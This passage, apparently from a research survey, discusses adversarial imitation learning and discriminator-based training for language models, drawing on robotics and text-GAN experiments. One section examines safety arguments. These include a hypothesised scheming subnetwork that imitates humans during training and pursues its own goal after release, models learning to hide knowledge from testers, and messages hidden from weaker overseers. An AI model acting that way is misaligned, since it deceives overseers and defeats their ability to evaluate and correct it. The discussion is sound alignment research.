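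The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the model set the action itself, without access to the hidden fact $h$. The model's choice carries no information about $h$, so the factor $P(a\mid h)$ drops out.

In Ortega and colleagues' second example, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by six. A pull that pays nothing divides those odds by only three, so a failed pull still doubles the odds in favour of the arm that failed. This imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of the three twenty-pull runs shown. With the corrected beliefs, the imitator was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

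In a conversation, the hidden fact might be what the user means or whether a claim is true. A model that guesses wrong may keep writing as if a well-informed person had made the guess. Ortega and colleagues expect little difference between the two beliefs when the observations reveal the hidden fact, as a detailed prompt often would. They propose asking the expert what he or she would have done after each of the model's own actions, much as DAgger does. They show that recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general, however many there are.

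More hopefully for adversarial imitation, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that methods that learn from the policy's own runs, among which they count GAIL, can eventually match the demonstrator's average performance if the hidden fact becomes clear over time and early mistakes are recoverable. Training penalises a run that keeps pulling a failing arm because it looks unlike an expert's. In a 2,000-step test with five arms, an imitator with the corrected beliefs matched the expert wherever the feedback carried information. For some settings, the uncorrected imitator picked an arm at random and never left it. These imitators applied the two formulas directly and had no discriminator, so the test is better evidence for the explanation than for any particular training method.

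Adversarial training should therefore help most in long conversations and agent tasks, where later messages reveal earlier mistakes. It offers much less protection when the episode ends after a single answer. In the example of Weihs and colleagues, opening the wrong door is also final, so learning from its own runs would not lead an imitator to the coded door.

### Knowing more than the demonstrators

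The pressure reverses when the model is better informed than the people it imitates. Suppose people answer a question correctly 30% of the time, repeat a common misconception 10% of the time, and otherwise say that they don't know. If the model always gives the correct answer, an ideal discriminator scores that answer only 0.23. It would score "I don't know" close to 1, because only people say it. Training therefore pushes the model to copy people's truthful "I don't know" in 60% of its answers, even though it knows the correct answer.

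A model that knows less than its demonstrators cannot match them exactly, but one that knows more can if it also knows which mistakes they make. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that imitating something exactly is generally harder than outperforming it. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. It is easier to build a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose games a scholar would mistake for the master's. A model that knew the right answers but couldn't predict people's errors would make errors of its own, and a good discriminator could detect the difference.

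Adversarial training rewards a model for withholding an answer, but it doesn't necessarily erase the knowledge. A different prompt or later training might still draw the answer out. Someone who tested only the model's ordinary answers would underestimate what it could do.

### A discriminator weaker than the policy

The model learns to withhold knowledge only where the discriminator can recognise that an answer is better than a human's. Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider a system that answers questions while a discriminator guesses whether a human wrote the answers. If the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the system learns only to write grammatical answers. The same argument applies to any property the discriminator can't assess.

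When the discriminator's score is the only reward, training neither encourages nor discourages properties that the discriminator can't detect. But if developers also reward a story for its literary quality, training encourages the model to copy a good published story, as long as the discriminator doesn't recognise it.

Yudkowsky concludes that a discriminator has to be at least as smart as the policy. Even this may not be enough, judging by Taylor and colleagues' discussion of oversight, because some things are easier to do than to detect. Examples are plagiarism and hiding a message in the least significant bits of an image, where it would look like random noise to anyone without the key, however intelligent. But checking can also be easier than producing. A weak discriminator with the right reference book could catch many of the bluffs in the table above.

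### The dispute over whether imitating humans is safe

Christiano was drawn to mimicry mainly because it promised that an AI system would never do anything its user wouldn't do. The block-stacking robot shows that such a system may not be useful, but a robot that always drops its blocks poses little danger. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the correspondingly narrow argument that an advanced system trained by supervised learning to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction.

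They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that gained total control and accepted human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well. They therefore regard indistinguishability from humans as a safe target, and ask anyone who predicts disaster to explain carefully how training would miss it.

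David Krueger had offered such an explanation in a short 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* A flexible model trained to copy human decisions will probably learn to plan, because planning produced those decisions, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as the human does. For example, the human might consider only the next few years, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. Such a planner might seek power or resources because they help with almost any goal. Krueger was uncertain how much this matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and that developers could restrict the model to prevent planning.

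Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all of its training data. Even very thorough human effort looks nothing like an attempt to take over the world to be sure of success, so the data count against an unlimited planner. A model that copied people in most situations and planned without limit in a few would be needlessly complicated. The reply is convincing where a human and an unlimited planner would act differently in the recorded situations, but weaker where they wouldn't. For example, a record of someone answering emails for an afternoon may contain no moment at which planning further ahead would have changed what they did.

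Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument adapted from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, in which part of the network has its own goal, imitates people during training to avoid being changed, and pursues that goal after release. They point out that such a network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the scheming part would only approve the other part's output. A constant could do this equally well, so further training should gradually remove the scheming part. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's design, for instance on whether the two parts share weights.

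In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a reader who shared their conclusion objected to their premise about history. The reader argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history contains no evidence of what a person with that ability would do. Another reader replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before that point. An exact imitator would have human abilities as well as human motives, so the objection applies mainly to inexact ones. The worrying case is an imitator with human-like drives and much greater abilities, as in Christiano's example. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also calls this combination potentially dangerous.

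Nearly exact imitation also leaves room for harm. If no classifier can identify the source of a response more than 50.5% of the time, up to 1% of the policy's responses could still do something no human would do. At a million responses a day, that is 10,000 responses. Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but he thinks the copy loses this guarantee if it only has to fool a human judge. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube correctly and also makes the computer's memory chips send out phone signals. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible and does not rely on it.

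Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. Discriminator-style alignment falls between the two. The discriminator gives reinforcement learning the goal of seeming human, but the policy still maximises a learned score, even where that score is wrong. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for advanced systems, a KL penalty towards a model that predicts humans may not be a dependable safeguard either.

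A reader of *Imitation learning considered unsafe* suggested that the discriminator could protect against dangerous plans. If a human wouldn't carry out such a plan, a discriminator as capable as the policy, with access to the policy's internal states, should detect that the plan isn't human. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to have such an ideal discriminator in time. An ordinary discriminator is trained only on outputs the policy has already produced, so a dangerous act that first appears after release would never have lowered the policy's reward.

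### Assumptions that experiments could check

Christiano's argument requires that the human writers be more able than the model and that they sometimes fail in ways it can copy. Researchers could create both conditions by giving the writers documents that the model doesn't receive, and by controlling how often the writers fail to answer. If he is right, the model should fail to answer more often than the writers do, and it should bluff less often when the discriminator gets the documents. To check for differences the discriminator missed, researchers could train a new, larger classifier to distinguish the finished model's answers from human ones. If it did so easily, the original discriminator was too weak.

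Researchers could also test Krueger's concern on a small scale by training an imitator on the moves of a program that plans exactly five steps ahead, then testing it where planning ten steps ahead would lead to a different move. Repeating the test with more varied demonstrations would show how much data it takes to rule out the longer horizon, which Cohen and Hutter's reply depends on. Their claim that training gradually removes a scheming part is harder to test. Researchers could implant a hidden behaviour in a model and measure whether further imitation training removes it, but an implanted behaviour might be more or less durable than one that arose by itself.

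These thought experiments cannot show what a person would do with powers that nobody has had. An imitator with such powers would have no demonstrations to copy, and a discriminator would have no human behaviour to compare it with.

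## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid robot run. Their demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward, so the same reward could be used to score both imitator and demonstrator. The table gives average scores on five of the tasks, with the smallest set of demonstrations they tried for each.

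| Task | Demonstrations | Random actions | Supervised copying | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopper) | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm that touches a target) | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

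GAIL matched the demonstrator on three of these tasks, where supervised copying did badly. The exception was Reacher, where GAIL with 4 demonstrations did worse on average than random actions and needed 11 to match supervised copying.

The imitator received only every twentieth step of each demonstrated run, which made supervised copying look worse than it otherwise would. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used the same set-up and notes that supervised copying is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrated runs are complete. SFT uses every token of a demonstrated response, so GAIL's lead in the table is a poor guide to how much a language model would gain from a discriminator.

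The scores are also fairly consistent with the demonstrator's performance being a ceiling for the imitator. Among the bigger robots, GAIL exceeded the demonstrator most on Humanoid with 240 demonstrations, scoring about 8% higher on a scale where random actions score zero. The demonstrator's scores there varied much more between runs than GAIL's (a standard deviation of 1,751, against 61). GAIL would produce this pattern if it avoided the demonstrator's occasional bad runs, much as voting removes scattered errors.

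### Lost and blended behaviours

Each of these tasks had a single demonstrator doing one thing, so the results provide little evidence about mode collapse. In 2017 three groups trained GAIL on mixed demonstrations. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) reports the clearest failures, from training on pooled, unlabelled demonstrations of several skills.

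| Demonstrated behaviours | Plain GAIL | With a rewarded latent code |
|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching 2 targets | 1 target | Both |
| Arm reaching 4 targets | 2 targets | All 4, or 2 with a continuous code |
| Walker running forwards, running backwards, jumping | Jumping only | All three |
| Humanoid running forwards, running backwards, balancing | Balancing only | All three, with backward running weaker |

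A latent code is a randomly drawn extra input to the policy that can select a behaviour. In plain GAIL the policy also received the code, but nothing encouraged the policy to use it. Hausman and colleagues added a network $Q$ that predicts the code $c$ from the situation and action, and gave the policy a bonus proportional to $\log Q(c\mid s,a)$. If the policy behaves identically under every code, $Q$ cannot predict the code and the policy loses the bonus. To detect collapse, they ran the trained policy under each value of the code and measured which targets it reached or which task's reward it received. During training, a high or rising error in $Q$ was a warning sign.

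The bonus rewards varied behaviour even when the demonstrators all behaved the same way, which is a drawback for anyone who wants an indistinguishable copy. When Hausman and colleagues gave the arm a single target and demonstrations that all reached it the same way, the policy learned two different routes. The developer also has to choose the number of codes. A continuous code avoids that choice, but in the experiment with four targets, the policy trained with one found only two.

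Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, used the same kind of bonus in a driving simulator and found a different failure. Their 80 human demonstrations showed a car overtaking another on the left or on the right. A policy trained with plain GAIL overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. They attribute this to a discriminator that scores each situation-action pair separately, so a policy can match most of the pairs even if none of its complete runs resembles a human one. With the bonus, each of the code's two values came to correspond to overtaking on one side. The guessing network, trained without labels, classified 82% of the human situation-action pairs correctly, compared with 50% for chance and 91% for a network trained with labels.

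Most of the recent methods for language models score a complete response, so a response that blends two styles in a way no person would should score lower. Language models also have a more flexible output than the driving policy, which sampled its steering from a bell curve of fixed width around one value. Without the code, that policy could not favour both left and right in the same situation. A language model can give 50% probability to each of two opening words and then continue consistently from whichever it sampled. Some of the variety lost in control experiments therefore reflects a limited policy and shouldn't carry over to language models.

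Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, collected 1,200 demonstrations from 60 walking policies with different speeds and styles. Plain GAIL mixed the gaits and produced far less variety, although they judged this from video and reported no measure of diversity. They then trained an encoder to summarise each demonstration as a list of numbers, and gave this summary to both the policy and the discriminator. This gave each demonstration its own reward, so a policy that always walked in one style would score badly on demonstrations of other styles. The trained policy matched the speeds of individual demonstrations more closely than a policy trained by supervised copying alone.

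A prompt conditions a language model much as the summary conditioned the walker. A model that answered every question with a poem would fail against a discriminator that also received the question. But Wang and colleagues' argument requires the summary to determine most of the demonstrator's behavior, and a prompt such as "write a short story" determines very little of the response. Their result therefore supports the prediction that variety will survive better across prompts than among answers to the same prompt.

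### Rewards that favour longer or shorter runs

A policy can earn a high adversarial reward for reasons unrelated to what the discriminator has learned. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, and the alternative $\log D$ is always negative. In many control tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over or completes its task, and the policy receives no reward afterwards. A positive reward therefore encourages the policy to keep the run going, and a negative one encourages it to end the run quickly.

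Kostrikov and colleagues showed how strong this bias is by replacing the discriminator with an untrained one that scored every action 0.5. On Hopper, where a run ends when the robot falls, the constant positive reward trained a policy to about a third of the demonstrator's score without any demonstrations, which was better than supervised copying. Some of GAIL's success on Hopper and similar tasks may therefore come from the sign of its reward.

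The same bias is harmful when the demonstrator finishes quickly. In the paper's small example, the demonstrator moves from situation 1 to situation 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the policy goes back to situation 1 once before finishing. An ideal discriminator trained against this policy gives a reward of 0.69 for each move from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the move to the goal and 0 for the step back. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the detour earns 2.44 and the demonstrator's direct route earns 1.78. The discriminator correctly identifies the step back as something the demonstrator never does, but it can't give that step a negative reward.

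The link between these rewards and the standard divergences assumes that all runs have the same length. Kostrikov and colleagues approximate this by treating "the run is over" as another situation for the discriminator to learn a reward for. If demonstrators finish early, being finished becomes evidence that a run came from a demonstrator, and so earns reward. The researchers tested the change on a simulated arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, using 600 demonstrations people recorded in virtual reality. Trained with GAIL's reward, the arm failed completely without the change and learned the task quickly with it.

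A much larger study supports their explanation. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents and varied more than 50 design choices. On tasks where better behaviour makes a run last longer, the positive reward did much better than the others, but its advantage disappeared once the discriminator could also score the end of a run.

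The reward's sign makes no difference when a language model earns a single reward for a complete response and is trained with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. The bias would return if each token earned its own reward and training added them up. If the discriminator scored every token 0.5, GAIL's reward would total 69 for a response of 100 tokens and 139 for one of 200, while $\log D$ would favour the shorter response by the same margin. This could happen even if the discriminator had learned nothing about length, so it is a separate problem from length shortcuts. Agents that choose when to stop using their tools could develop the same bias if developers rewarded every step.

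### Discriminators that use irrelevant cues

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. They used the true reward only for scoring, and it gave one point for each time step, out of 200, at which the task was solved. When the task was to lift a red block, an improved version of GAIL scored about 165 points. When they added irrelevant blue and green blocks, its score fell to about 30.

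The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues confirmed this by starting the policy's training runs from the same block positions as the demonstrations, which made the cue useless and greatly improved performance. They also recorded 25 held-out demonstrations. The discriminator's scores approached 1 on its training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it was classifying unfamiliar human behaviour as the robot's.

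The discriminator is expected to rely more on irrelevant differences as the policy improves. At first, it can recognise the policy by its clumsiness. Once the policy lifts blocks competently, only irrelevant differences remain, and the reward stops guiding the policy towards the task, as density-ratio theory also predicts. The improved version of GAIL is designed to delay this by ending the policy's runs soon after they appear successful, so that success remains more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's records.

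The full remedy, TRAIL, uses the first 10 frames of each run, before either the person or the robot has done anything useful. Whenever the discriminator can tell the person's frames from the robot's at better than chance, training pushes it to stop using whatever cue it relies on. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks present. It works because the developer knows that the opening frames contain no evidence of skill. A language model's response has no comparable opening, since the first sentence already carries both style and substance.

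Irrelevant cues should be less of an obstacle for language models, however. The robot could not change where the blocks started, so it could never fool a discriminator that relied on those positions. As Żołna and colleagues point out, an image generator controls everything its discriminator receives. A language model likewise controls its whole response, and when the discriminator compares answers to the same prompt, the prompt can't reveal which answer came from the model. The model can learn to copy cues such as British spelling or a typical length until they no longer give it away, though this wastes training and leaves it with some unwanted habits.

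A discriminator that memorises demonstrations is a bigger concern, because a model could satisfy it only by reproducing those texts. Developers can check for this as Żołna and colleagues did, by comparing the discriminator's scores for demonstrations it was trained on with its scores for new ones. A large gap would mean that it was recognising particular texts in addition to the demonstrators' general way of writing.

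### Human and synthetic demonstrations

Most control experiments use a trained policy as the demonstrator because it can easily produce unlimited data. Orsini and colleagues tested whether their conclusions also held for human demonstrations on two tasks, in which a simulated hand opens a door or hammers a nail, and found that several did not. The log-odds reward worked best with synthetic demonstrations, but GAIL's reward worked best with human ones. Giving the discriminator actions as well as situations helped with synthetic demonstrations but made it do worse with human ones. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger regularisation (measures that discourage a network from fitting accidental details of its data) also worked better with human demonstrations.

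Orsini and colleagues suggest that an exact match with the human demonstrations may have been impossible. People could stop when they thought they had finished, but the policy had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so it sometimes had to make the same movement at a different speed. The log-odds reward reduces reverse KL, which has no upper limit when the policy does something the demonstrator never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind GAIL's reward is bounded, so it may better suit a policy that can't avoid some differences. People also hesitate, and if they usually pause before a decisive movement, that movement is rare in the data.

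Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are too few to establish a general rule. The difference in timing may explain much of the result, and some of the hammering demonstrations appear to be failures. The finding still matters for language models because Chi and colleagues and Wiliński and colleagues both took their demonstrations from stronger models. A method that works when a small model copies a large one may need a different reward or a more tightly regularised discriminator when the model copies people, whose answers are less uniform and sometimes unfinished or wrong.

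### Ways past the demonstrator ceiling

Li, Song and Ermon added a simple reward for speed to a version of their method without a latent code. Their human driver had tried to drive as fast as possible without colliding, and they measured the average distance per run.

| Driver | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Supervised copying | 702 |
| Plain GAIL | 914 |
| Improved GAIL without the speed reward | 1,124 |
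| Improved GAIL with the speed reward | 1,227 |
| Human | 1,204 |

The policy outperformed the human only with the added reward, as the theory predicts. But the margin is only 2%, and the paper doesn't report how much the distances varied. Most of the improvement over plain GAIL came from better optimisation, which brought the policy closer to the human without raising the limit that imitation places on performance.

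Peng and colleagues developed this division of labour further in 2021 with Adversarial Motion Priors, a method for animating simulated characters. A developer writes a reward for the goal, such as reaching a location or striking a target, and a discriminator trained on recordings of human movement supplies a reward for style. The policy maximises a weighted sum of the two,

$$r = w_{\text{goal}}\,r_{\text{goal}} + w_{\text{style}}\,r_{\text{style}}.$$

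The discriminator receives pairs of successive body positions but not the goal, so the recordings don't have to show anyone performing the task. The demonstrators limit how the character can move while still looking human, but not how well it performs the task. For language models, the closest equivalent would be a verifier that rewards correct answers and a discriminator that rewards answers written as a person might write them.

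Peng and colleagues report that a policy trained with this method on a large and varied set of recordings tends to imitate only a small part of the set and may neglect movements that would suit the task better. A goal reward further encourages this narrowing, because movements that help with the goal receive more reward than others that look equally human.

Rankings offer a route past the ceiling when nobody can write down a goal. Brown and colleagues' T-REX, from 2019, starts with demonstrations that somebody has ordered from worst to best. It learns a reward whose total $R(\tau)$ over a run $\tau$ explains the ranking, using the model

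$$P(\tau_j \text{ is better than } \tau_i)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}.$$

T-REX then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward. On most of the Atari games tested, this policy scored higher than the best demonstration, often by a wide margin. T-REX has no discriminator that compares the policy with the demonstrators, so training does not penalize the policy for outperforming them.

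Suppose three demonstrations show a robot running 10, 20 and 30 metres, ranked from worst to best. A reward of one point per metre fits this ranking and encourages the robot to run 40 metres, but a reward that stops rising at 30 metres fits it equally well. The ranking shows only that running farther is better within the range of the demonstrations, and T-REX relies on its reward network to extend the trend. Since the reward is then frozen, a policy can exploit any error in the extension.

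Brown and colleagues' D-REX, also from 2019, removes the need for a human ranking. It trains a policy by supervised copying, replaces more and more of the policy's actions with random ones, and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. It then learns a reward from this ranking, as T-REX does. On most of the tasks tested, D-REX also produced policies that beat the best demonstration. The assumption is reasonable for a game in which random moves lose points. For text, replacing words at random would mainly train a reward model to penalise garbled answers, which would help little in improving a fluent answer by a competent writer. T-REX applies more directly to language models, because developers commonly use its formula to train preference reward models for RLHF.

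### Turning scores into rewards

The choice of rule for turning discriminator scores into rewards has remained an active question. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to propose new rules, testing 200 candidates by how closely the resulting policies matched their demonstrators on a simplified Space Invaders game. With $x$ for the logarithm of the density ratio, the best rule was

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\left[\tanh(x)+1\right].$$

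| Density ratio | $x$ | GAIL, $-\log(1-D)$ | Log-odds | $\log D$ | Discovered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | −2 | 0.13 | −2 | −2.13 | 0.002 |
| 0.37 | −1 | 0.31 | −1 | −1.31 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 2.7 | 1 | 1.31 | 1 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
| 7.4 | 2 | 2.13 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.86 |

On the game used for the search, policies trained with the discovered rule came 20% closer to the demonstrator's behaviour than those trained with GAIL's reward, and scored 12.5% higher. The rule also gave the best results on two other simplified Atari games. On five simulated robots it had the highest average score, although the log-odds reward had a slightly better median. The log-odds and $\log D$ rewards did poorly on the games, probably because they were mostly negative and so encouraged the policy to end games early, an effect Kostrikov and colleagues had described.

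Chirra and colleagues attribute the improved stability to two properties of the rule: it never exceeds 1, and it gives almost no reward to a nearly random policy, for which GAIL's reward is still clearly positive. But when they repeated the comparison on the three games with five ways of regularising the discriminator, the new rule scored higher with three and GAIL's with two. The largest difference, 0.80 against 0.32 on a scale where the demonstrator scores 1, came from a regulariser with which GAIL's reward performed especially badly.

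They also found that the new rule produced policies with lower entropy, close to that of a policy trained on the true reward, which they interpreted as a sign of a clearer signal. Lower entropy is usually an improvement in a task with one best action, but it could hurt a language model that should give varied answers. A search that scored candidate rules on open-ended writing might therefore select a different one.

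GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so adding a constant to the reward or doubling it has no effect. This removes some of the differences between the rules, but the relative spacing of rewards still matters. For three responses with $x$ equal to −2, −1 and 0, the middle response gets an advantage of 0.11 under $\log D$, 0 under the log-odds, −0.27 under GAIL's rule and −0.57 under the discovered rule. Training therefore makes that response slightly more frequent under $\log D$ and clearly less frequent under the discovered rule.

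### Differences from language models

A policy needs many trials to learn what a robot's actions do. Ho and Ermon used 25 million steps of simulated experience for most of their robots and 75 million for the humanoid. Kostrikov and colleagues reduced the number of steps about tenfold on average by reusing records from earlier policies, but this meant training the discriminator partly on behaviour the policy had abandoned. When a language model writes single answers, there is less need to train the discriminator on old outputs.

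The networks in these experiments were also much smaller: Ho and Ermon's humanoid policy had about 50,000 parameters, compared with billions in the models that Chi and colleagues trained. A policy that starts from random weights has to learn every skill separately, and it can collapse to whichever one first earns a good score. The collapses that Hausman and colleagues observed therefore probably overstate the danger for a model that can already produce every kind of answer.

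Starting from supervised copying doesn't always protect the policy. When Orsini and colleagues tried it, the policy usually deteriorated quickly before recovering, so the final gain was small. They attribute this to the discriminator and the critic (a network that predicts future reward), which both started with random weights. GRPO has no critic, and Chi and colleagues train the discriminator before adversarial training begins, which may be why their warm-up helped so much more.

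Control experiments use few demonstrations, sometimes only four runs thinned to about 200 situation-action pairs. *SD2AIL* (2025) supplements such small sets with synthetic demonstrations from a diffusion model. Chi and colleagues' set is much larger, which makes it harder for a discriminator to succeed by memorising demonstrations, but it has only one demonstration per prompt. Hausman and colleagues gave their discriminator many examples of every skill on the same robot, and the policy still dropped some skills.

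## Experiments with text generators before large language models

Between 2016 and 2020, several groups trained text generators against discriminators. These generators are more like today's policies than a walking robot is, because they choose one word at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Most were small recurrent networks, which process text word by word, and most wrote single sentences without a prompt. The usual alternative was likelihood training, which has the same objective as SFT. For about two years the adversarial generators seemed better, until researchers compared variety as well as quality.

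### A reward for sampled words

Gradients don't pass through sampled words, so *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) treated the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score as its reward. Current methods still do this.

Their discriminator could score only complete sequences. To judge a word in the middle of a sentence, SeqGAN finished the sentence $N$ times from that point and averaged the scores of the completed versions $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(N)}$:

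$$Q(\text{word}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\left(y^{(n)}\right).$$

SeqGAN (Yu and colleagues, 2017) estimates the reward for each word by sampling several completions of the text from that point and averaging the discriminator's scores for them. This identifies which words were responsible for a good or bad score, but it requires many extra samples. Yu and colleagues first trained the generator to maximize the likelihood of the training text, then alternated between updating the generator and the discriminator. Training became unstable when they updated the generator many times per discriminator update, because the outdated discriminator gave misleading rewards.

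The main test in "SeqGAN: Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets with Policy Gradient" used 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens from a randomly initialised network as demonstrations. Because this network's probabilities were known exactly, a generator could be scored by the average negative log-probability that the network gave to its outputs, where lower is better. SeqGAN, the adversarially trained generator, scored 8.74, and likelihood training scored 9.04. Seventy experts also judged whether people had written each of 60 short Chinese poems. They attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to people, compared with 42% for likelihood training and 60% for the real poems.

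### Scores that favour repetition

The score in the main test equals the reverse KL divergence plus the generator's own entropy $H$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{model}}}\left[-\log p_{\text{source}}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{source}}) + H(p_{\text{model}}).$$

A generator can therefore improve its score by becoming less varied, even if it moves further from the source. Suppose people close their letters with "Best wishes" 50% of the time, "Kind regards" 30% and "Yours" 20%. A perfect copy scores 1.03, and a generator that always writes "Best wishes" gets a better score of 0.69.

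*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed how much this mattered by lowering the sampling temperature of a generator trained only by likelihood. LeakGAN, in the table below, is a successor to SeqGAN that passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator.

| Generator | Score on the synthetic task (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
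| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The last row has the best score, but at that temperature the generator keeps producing the same sequence. The original experiments compared adversarial generators, which training had already made less varied, with likelihood models at a temperature of 1.

The measures for real text had the same weakness. BLEU, the most common one, counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a reference text, so a model that repeats one good sentence gets a perfect score. Human ratings can also miss the problem. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, note that raters usually see one sample at a time and so can't tell that other kinds of sentence are missing. In their tests, a simple version of SeqGAN received slightly higher human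 ratings than a model trained by likelihood (3.49 against 3.37 out of 5, a difference within the noise). But a language model trained on SeqGAN's outputs predicted real sentences less well than one trained on the likelihood model's outputs, which suggests that SeqGAN's outputs covered less of what people write.

### Comparing models across temperatures

When researchers also measured variety, they often found that one model was better on quality and another on variety, which made the models hard to compare. The figures below, which Caccia and colleagues collected for news sentences, are an example. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's outputs overlap with one another.

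| Source of the sentences | BLEU (higher means better quality) | Self-BLEU (lower means more variety) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Likelihood training beats LeakGAN on both measures, but SeqGAN has lower quality and more variety than likelihood training, so this single setting doesn't show which of those two is better. Caccia and colleagues settled such cases by sampling from each model at many temperatures and plotting quality against variety, which gives a curve for each model instead of a single point. If one model's curve lies above another's throughout, that model has better quality at every level of variety.

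Likelihood training had a better curve than every tested adversarial generator that used reinforcement learning, on both the synthetic task and the news data. The adversarial generators were given an advantage, a search over 300 configurations that combined the best ideas from earlier papers, six times as many as for likelihood training. The best adversarial generators had the lowest learning rates and a lot of likelihood pretraining. Entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

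Two other groups reached compatible results with different measures. Semeniuta and colleagues tuned each method with 100 trials and retrained the best version seven times. By their measure of distance from real text, the best learning rate for the adversarial phase was the lowest available, which amounted to skipping that phase. *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) measured how well SeqGAN predicted held-out Wikipedia text. SeqGAN needed 1.85 bits per character after likelihood pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training, and the figure kept worsening as adversarial training continued. Over 100 characters, that difference makes the real text about 16,000 times less probable under the model. This measure favours likelihood training, which optimises it directly, so the temperature sweep is fairer evidence.

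Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias, the original reason for using a discriminator, did less damage than the difficulties of adversarial training. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, offer a further explanation, which would apply even if adversarial training worked smoothly. They consider models that give a text $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{\sum_i\theta_i f_i(x)}$, where each feature $f_i$ might count a word and training adjusts its weight $\theta_i$. For such a model,

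$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i} D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{model}}}[f_i]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{human}}}[f_i].$$

The right-hand side measures how well feature $i$ separates the model's text from human text. If the model writes "the" too rarely, a discriminator could use that difference, but likelihood training would already be raising the weight of "the". At the optimum of likelihood training, every such difference is zero, so a discriminator that uses only the same features can't distinguish the model's text from human text.

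The equivalence fails when the model is much more limited than the discriminator. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling people's ages as uniform between zero and some maximum. Likelihood training has to set the maximum at the age of the oldest person alive, 119 when they wrote, so about a sixth of the modelled population is older than 100. A discriminator would favour a lower maximum. For current language models, this suggests that a discriminator built from the same network as the policy may add little to SFT that has converged. But SFT on a limited set of demonstrations may stop well short of the optimum the theorem assumes, so a discriminator might still help.

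### Training without likelihood pretraining

The best adversarial generators stayed close to their likelihood-trained starting points, so it was unclear whether adversarial training could produce a working text generator on its own. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) showed that it could, using ScratchGAN, a system whose generator initially produced random words.

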